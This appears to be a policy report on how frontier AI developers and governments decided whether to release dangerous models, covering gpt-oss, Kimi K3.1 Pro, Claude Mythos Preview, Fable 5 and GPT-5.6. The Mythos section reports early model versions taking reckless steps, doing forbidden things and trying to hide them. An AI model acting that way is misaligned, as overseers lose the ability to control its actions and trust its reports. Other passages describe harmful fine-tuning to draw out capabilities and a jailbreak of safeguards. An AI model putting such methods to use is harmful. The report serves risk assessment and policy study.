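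In biology, the harmful version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On four tests run by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, a leading open model. It was generally stronger than three competing open models on OpenAI's tests, but on most of those tests at least one of the three scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

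In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The harmful version did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving three-quarters of the puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. Someone searching a copied program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. In simulated company networks, every model, including o3, failed without hints, so this test provides no basis for comparing them.

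OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the harmful versions had not reached the High level. METR and SecureBio were among the outsiders who commented on the study. OpenAI decided that the release would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology, and went ahead.

That decision depended heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in biology, but o3 had beaten most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Someone who thought o3 was already too dangerous to give away could have accepted all of OpenAI's measurements and still opposed the release.

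Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training material covered only some of the relevant skills, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their comparison with open rivals was more cautious because they improved only gpt-oss and did no harmful training on the rivals.

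### When small steps add up

Because OpenAI could not intervene after the release, it gave marginal risk more weight than it had for earlier models. But the permanence of open releases is also a reason to monitor total risk, since earlier open models remain available.

Scores from CAISI on a test of exploiting flaws in web applications show how the total can grow. Each of these open models set a new high among those that CAISI compared:

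| Open model | Released | Score | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | – |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 |

If a rule had let developers publish any model that scored no more than ten points above the best open one, all three later models would have passed, and the best score would still have almost doubled in ten months. Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

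OpenAI had partly guarded against it, because whether a harmful version of gpt-oss would reach the High threshold does not depend on what rivals have published. But the company's policy lets it relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system, and other developers may have no such threshold.

Developers can also reply that withholding a model achieves little because their rivals' models remain available. That is a fair defence for one company, but a regulator that oversees every company could compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date. With DeepSeek R1 as the baseline and the same ten-point allowance, the May model would have passed and gpt-oss would have failed. The regulator would still have to update the baseline occasionally, because defences improve too, and a model that can exploit only flaws that everyone has repaired is no longer much of a threat.

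### Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, tried to reduce a dangerous ability in a model before publishing its weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw its models get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it trained them for longer. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in a later training stage. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

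Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
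| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of that improvement must have come from training that Moonshot kept, probably because a model that gets better at reading, running and correcting code also gets better at breaking it. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it may also have retained whatever K3 had learned about security.

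Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison makes the release look safer than it was, because safeguards keep criminals from using a closed model's full capabilities. DeepSeek's model is a more relevant comparison, because criminals could download it too.

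Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Almost five weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, released its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June and offers it only under restrictions. K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show which model is better.

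K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Neither model completed the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. Moonshot had therefore kept to its aim of staying behind the frontier, but it had still given everyone about as much hacking ability as Anthropic was restricting.

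Testers had been quicker with K3. Moonshot put it online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates. K3 was much weaker than the leading closed models. It could not take control through any of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, whereas the best comparison models managed 20 on average, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Offering a model online first lets outsiders test it while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. Moonshot left less than two weeks for this with each model, whereas the European Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

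### How well filtering lasts

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology texts out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. The reduction apparently made little difference.

More thorough filtering has worked better in experiments. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of models' training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than earlier researchers had tried against other safeguards. Training them on harmless text did not give them the knowledge either.

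That is still a small obstacle for a well-funded attacker. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula used for compute thresholds. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about nine hours. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could use thousands of times as much computation.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made knowledge harder to restore by suppressing it during training as well as filtering the data. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with data filtering alone. Other researchers have tried to make models forget things after training, but attackers can quickly undo this.

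Filtering may also work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. But the largest model in those studies had 5 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The team behind Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data.

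Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and keep most of biology, but a programmer needs to understand a flaw to repair it. Moonshot's results suggest that a developer would have to remove a good deal of ordinary programming to make a model bad at hacking.

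Filtering also has practical drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the expense of searching enormous datasets, errors by the filters, and damage to the quality of the data. Developers also have to decide what is dangerous before the model exists. If experts identify another danger later, the operator of an online service can add a filter within days. The developer of an open model would have to train a new version, and could not replace the copies people already had. Filtering also cannot stop a user from finding the missing documents and giving them to the model.

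### What people gain from open weights

An assessment that considered only misuse would always favour keeping weights private. But open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and analyse patient records without sending them to another company. Researchers can study how the model works inside and test it without the developer's permission. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but concede that few studies have measured the benefits of open-weight models themselves.

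Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that defenders gain as much as attackers. An attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to protect everything and cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them throughout important systems. An early poll of experts also suggested that attackers might have the advantage, at least in the short term. But an open model may be the only option for the many defenders who will never qualify for a closed model's trusted-access scheme, or who live in a country where the developer may not offer it.

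Delaying an open release can reduce the danger while preserving much of the benefit. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure. Defenders with access to closed models can use those months to repair flaws before everyone can download a model that finds them. Users who already have a slightly older open model lose little by waiting. But the delay protects people only if other developers of open models wait too, and it doesn't help defenders who cannot use the closed models.

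### Attackers, evidence and export controls

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test an open model. They would rate the attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, each on a common scale. Medical researchers often publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot change the question after seeing the results. In the same way, a company that had said it was worried about a well-funded group could not later claim that it had only meant amateurs.

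Wallace and colleagues had already described their attacker's expertise, equipment and budget. A common scale would let other developers test rival models against the same attacker. But a fixed profile suits an open model less well over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a modification that cost $1 million at release would cost $250,000 four years later, and people would still have the weights. Zhang also leaves the acceptable level of risk to future work, so two companies that agree on the attacker could still disagree about the release.

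Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks, and otherwise restrict access or withhold the model. At present, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The proposal is stricter than OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss, because finding little added danger would not be enough to justify release. The requirement may also be impossible to meet, because tests that find no danger do not prove a model safe. Somebody would have to decide how much evidence was enough, or no highly capable model would qualify.

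Governments have few options once a model's weights are published. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to two closed Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic could comply by switching them off. Nobody can switch off weights that have been downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if they apply to something an identifiable company still holds, such as advanced chips or unpublished weights. Chip controls are hard to enforce, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

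The Chinese government has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, which the US government cannot do directly. In October 2026, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and restrictions on AI tools that help find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. Officials would have to decide whether such rules covered a general-purpose model that can find flaws but has many other uses. They would have to do so before publication, because posting the weights online exports them to every country at once.

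## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld outside the written policy

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and offered it only to selected organisations, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

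### From training to a restricted release

Anthropic explained the decision in a system card published on 7 April. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic's staff use new models in their work, and the company worried that this one might damage its internal systems. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February.

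In further tests, Mythos Preview found flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It turned many of them into exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a flaw, with little human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

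A small group of outside users also tried the model. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, called their feedback "overwhelmingly clear". Anthropic then decided to restrict the launch. Graham said the company had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone, so it did not have to cancel a public release.

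Under the resulting programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They may use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised them free use worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic monitors these users with classifiers that look for three kinds of request. "Prohibited" requests, such as those for a computer worm, are almost never legitimate. "High risk dual use" requests, such as those for an exploit, are sometimes legitimate but could lead to serious harm. "Dual use" requests, such as those to search for flaws, are often harmless. Anthropic blocks none of these requests for its partners because it has vetted the partners. For a general release, it planned to block prohibited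 requests and most high risk dual use requests.

### A saturated test and what replaced it

Anthropic had been measuring hacking ability partly with Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It gave Mythos Preview 35 of them, ten times each, and the model saturated the test by solving every puzzle every time. A rule requiring restrictions above a score of 90 per cent would have applied to Mythos Preview, but would have treated it the same as a model that could only just solve those puzzles.

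Mythos Preview outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on harder tests. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, it succeeded on 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 per cent for Opus 4.6. The difference was larger in a test on an old version of Firefox, where models had to turn known crashes into exploits. Opus 4.6 had previously managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably and could use four different flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one. Anthropic had left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the result does not show that the model could take over a fully protected browser.

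Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

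The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. In tests by other outside partners, Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured and updated secure environment. But the institute expected the model to do better if it could work for longer. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

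Anthropic now tests its models more on real software than on puzzles. This is closer to what attackers do, but the results are harder for outsiders to check, because a company cannot safely publish a flaw until someone has repaired it. Anthropic therefore published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for many of the unrepaired flaws. When it later reveals the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that they have not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious.

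### Why the policy rated the risk as low

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its scaling policy. It also concludes in the card that "catastrophic risks remain low".

Both statements can be true because the policy did not cover hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version then in force, named four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic rated the risk from each, but none of the ratings included any help the model might give human criminals in breaking into computers.

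The policy also reserved the word "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could cost tens of billions of dollars without reaching that level. But Anthropic's separate compliance framework uses a definition like California's, which has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A single large cyberattack could therefore be catastrophic under the compliance framework but not under the policy.

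Anthropic had considered hacking in its 2024 policy, which noted that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's policy already had a hacking threshold, and the European Code required one. Anthropic chose to focus its first Risk Report, in February 2026, on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

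The rewritten policy took effect on 24 February, the same day wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, finds it "kind of wild" that Anthropic left hacking out of the policy when it already knew about the model, and argues that the policy's failure to detect the danger "should be alarming". Anthropic may not yet have known how well the model could hack, since the system card places those findings after internal use began. But in August hacking was still not one of the policy's four dangers, even though, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it accounted for more of the changes in that month's Risk Report than anything else.

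Any rule that lists dangers in advance can have gaps like this, as the 2012 biology policy did with mousepox. But a hacking threshold like OpenAI's, which requires sufficient safeguards before release, would probably have led Anthropic to much the same decision, because Anthropic did not think it had sufficient safeguards. The case is therefore stronger evidence against Anthropic's choice of dangers than against listing dangers in advance.

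With a written threshold, outsiders could also have known what would end the restriction. In announcements in May and June, Anthropic described the safeguards it needed as "far stronger" and "highly robust", but did not say what test result would be sufficient.

The policy's wording could also be too broad. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met its threshold for helping expert-backed teams make new weapons, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic decided that this did not count because it had meant help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it changed the wording in May. It had therefore departed from the literal wording of this threshold, and it also restricted Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to.

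Even the rule about when to publish needed interpretation. The policy required Anthropic to publish an updated discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the delay probably broke the rule, because the policy did not define public deployment and there is no obvious reason to count the later partners' access as public but not the earlier partners'. For some models used only inside the company, the policy also set a 30-day deadline, which began when Anthropic determined that a model posed significant additional risks. The policy did not specify when Anthropic had to decide this.

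Mowshowitz supported withholding the model and was somewhat reassured that Anthropic did so without a rule requiring it. He thinks the outcome depends on trust, because a company with good sense will act without being ordered to, and a policy will not restrain a company that lacks it. That may be true of a voluntary policy, which the company can rewrite, but it is less true of a law, which can bind a company even if its executives would rather release the model.

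### Subjective judgements and mistakes found late

Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that its assessments increasingly rely on "subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". To decide whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research, for example, it relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model. Some staff at first credited the model with major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea rather than making a discovery of its own. Such checks make the company's judgement more credible, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

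Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered mistakes that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do and overestimate how reliably people could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. It is not confident that it has found every such problem. In a separate report on the model's alignment, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but considered this standard of work insufficient for more capable models.

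The 24-hour review also missed important behaviour. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless steps to finish a task, and in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions they did something forbidden and then tried to hide it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only once employees were using the model. The reviewers had found it hard to imitate the long tasks on connected systems that concerned them most. Anthropic saw no clear case of concealment in the final version, but it had let staff use the earlier versions before it understood how they behaved.

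### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Several security experts thought the announcement overstated the threat. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls it "a PR success, if nothing else". He says many cybersecurity professors saw the model as roughly what they had expected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it "a big deal" but not a disaster. He compared the institute's tests against weak defences to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

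Swire and Martin also pointed to incentives. Swire said that security companies and corporate security chiefs have good reason to emphasise the worst possible outcome, even if they expect something much milder. Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Anthropic also stood to gain, since it planned to charge its partners once their free credits ran out.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus also expected the danger to be smaller than claimed, citing the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf. In June the security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

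Others thought the restriction was right. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, admired it. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's account partly because so many large technology and security companies had joined the programme and would soon have noticed if the claims were false. Swire's point about incentives weakens this argument in the case of security firms, which can sell more products when people are worried. His point applies less to Mozilla, which had to fix whatever flaws the model found in Firefox.

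The independent tests support Anthropic on the most important point, the model's skill. Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the AI Security Institute's results backed up the company's claims. Schneier may still be partly right, because Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. But it considers Mythos Preview better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. Swire listed easier exploitation of known flaws among the risks, and the Firefox test showed a large improvement in exploiting them.

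### What defenders found and fixed

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

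Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and people checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were real and serious. Each report took time to check and write, and maintainers then had to design a repair. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

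Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for open-source software in May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer ones in November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |

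The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known repair also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. In May, Anthropic could reasonably attribute the low share to the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. That no longer explains the November figure, because even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by then would still have had no known repair more than five months later.

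These figures probably make the programme look less effective than it was. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and may decide that a real flaw is not worth fixing. The totals also include minor flaws, some unchecked reports, and flaws found by other Claude models. They leave out the software that Glasswing partners repaired themselves. But the public record was limited. In June, the security company VulnCheck found that the dashboard had listed only 27 repaired flaws in the almost three weeks since its launch, although Anthropic had reported 88 with published advisories.

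### How much time the restriction bought

Graham predicted in April that other companies would release similar models in 6 to 18 months, but the same Axios article reported that OpenAI was already finishing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack that month, and by May both it and Mythos Preview were well above the trend the institute had estimated from earlier models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted weeks. The restriction remained useful because OpenAI also limited access to its model's full hacking abilities.

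Keeping access narrow was difficult. In April a small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation could help protect a great many people, but also added a place from which access might leak.

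On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a week later it released Fable 5, a similar model that passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic described these safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. It had wanted safeguards precise enough to allow legitimate security work, but Fable 5's were much less precise. The public waited about two months for a model of this class, and the US government interrupted access to it later in June.

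Security professionals waited longer for the full abilities. In October, Anthropic let them apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

People who wanted a model they could download and use without restrictions waited longest. In early November, about seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's later Mythos 5 in some simulated attacks. The delay helped companies like Mozilla that could repair their own software quickly much more than it helped many open-source projects. Those projects needed more people to check reports of flaws and write repairs, and extra time would not help without them.

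## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: US government control without published criteria

In April 2026 Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. By the end of June, a government directive had led the company to switch off two later models, and US officials were approving the first customers for OpenAI's next model. The officials published no criteria for which models needed these restrictions. In August they completed a framework for future reviews, which they kept secret.

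The government had been increasing its testing since the spring. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials then argued for weeks about how strict and compulsory a wider programme should be.

### A classified test and a secret threshold

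President Trump settled that argument, on paper, with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
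2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that description. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

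The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the process could apply to a model like Mythos Preview that the public never receives. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Developers take part voluntarily. Nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", under a clause that Just Security describes as an addition to an earlier draft.

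NSA staff are following a fixed rule if they apply the same secret threshold to every model, but a developer that cannot see the threshold cannot tell whether they are doing this or deciding each case as they like.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened before it had finished either the test or the threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The department used its export control powers instead of the new executive order, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind.

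Officials were worried about a reported jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5's hacking abilities. The report apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. An official also told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

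In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, in which Fable 5 found a few simple, known flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

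Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. It had designed the safeguards to make such a method hard to find, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

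Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added almost no risk. That is a good argument if the technique was as limited as the company described. But officials may have feared that somebody could extend it to more serious flaws, and a demonstration on simple flaws would not rule that out. Anthropic was also losing business, so it was not a neutral judge. The official's other reason, the weakness of the government's own defences, did not depend on how narrow the jailbreak was.

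Anthropic also warned that almost all new releases would stop if every company had to withdraw a model because of one narrow jailbreak. This is probably right, since no developer can promise that its safeguards will never fail. A workable rule would have to specify how serious a failure must be before the government acts.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports. Anthropic announced that it would:

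- give federal authorities its leading models before release, so that they could test them for weaknesses;
- assign research teams to deal with the government's concerns;
- work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is, and on a shared plan for responding.

It is unclear whether officials required any of these promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not tell from his statement what its own model would need.

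The proposed scale could make a future dispute easier to settle. In June, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the government treated it as a reason to suspend the model, but the two sides had no agreed measure of severity. If a published scale had run from 1 to 5, with suspension required only at 4 or above, they could at least have argued about the score. Someone would still have had to judge how easily attackers could extend the technique.

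### Twenty approved companies for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

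On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but objected to making the process permanent. It released the model broadly on 9 July.

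OpenAI's own tests had put the model's strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a widely used AI chip.

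Sol could have "Mythos-like" capability and still be below OpenAI's Critical level, because OpenAI reserves that level for unprecedented dangers, while officials were comparing Sol with a model that was already under restrictions. OpenAI's own results supported the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

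OpenAI acknowledged that no set of test thresholds could capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release, so it partly shared the officials' caution. But "Mythos-like" would be a poor rule for other developers. It doesn't specify a test or how close to Mythos a model has to be, and officials might mean something different by it a year later, when many models had the same abilities.

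The government treated the two companies differently:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Compulsory export-control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after Fable 5's launch | Before launch |
| Reported concern | A way past the safeguards | Hacking ability similar to Mythos |
| Access at first | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
| Time until general or previous access | 18 days | 13 days |

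OpenAI later released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September. OpenAI's policy allows the release of such a model if the safeguards are sufficient. The company had earlier limited GPT-5.6, which was below that threshold, at the government's request. The executive order does not require officials to publish their findings on any model, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether officials judged the two models by the same test.

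### A framework that companies could not copy

The White House said it had completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the final version with selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some of the people expected to follow the framework were relying on memory.

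Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access, keep the model in a highly secure environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, so that the government would test something close to the final product.

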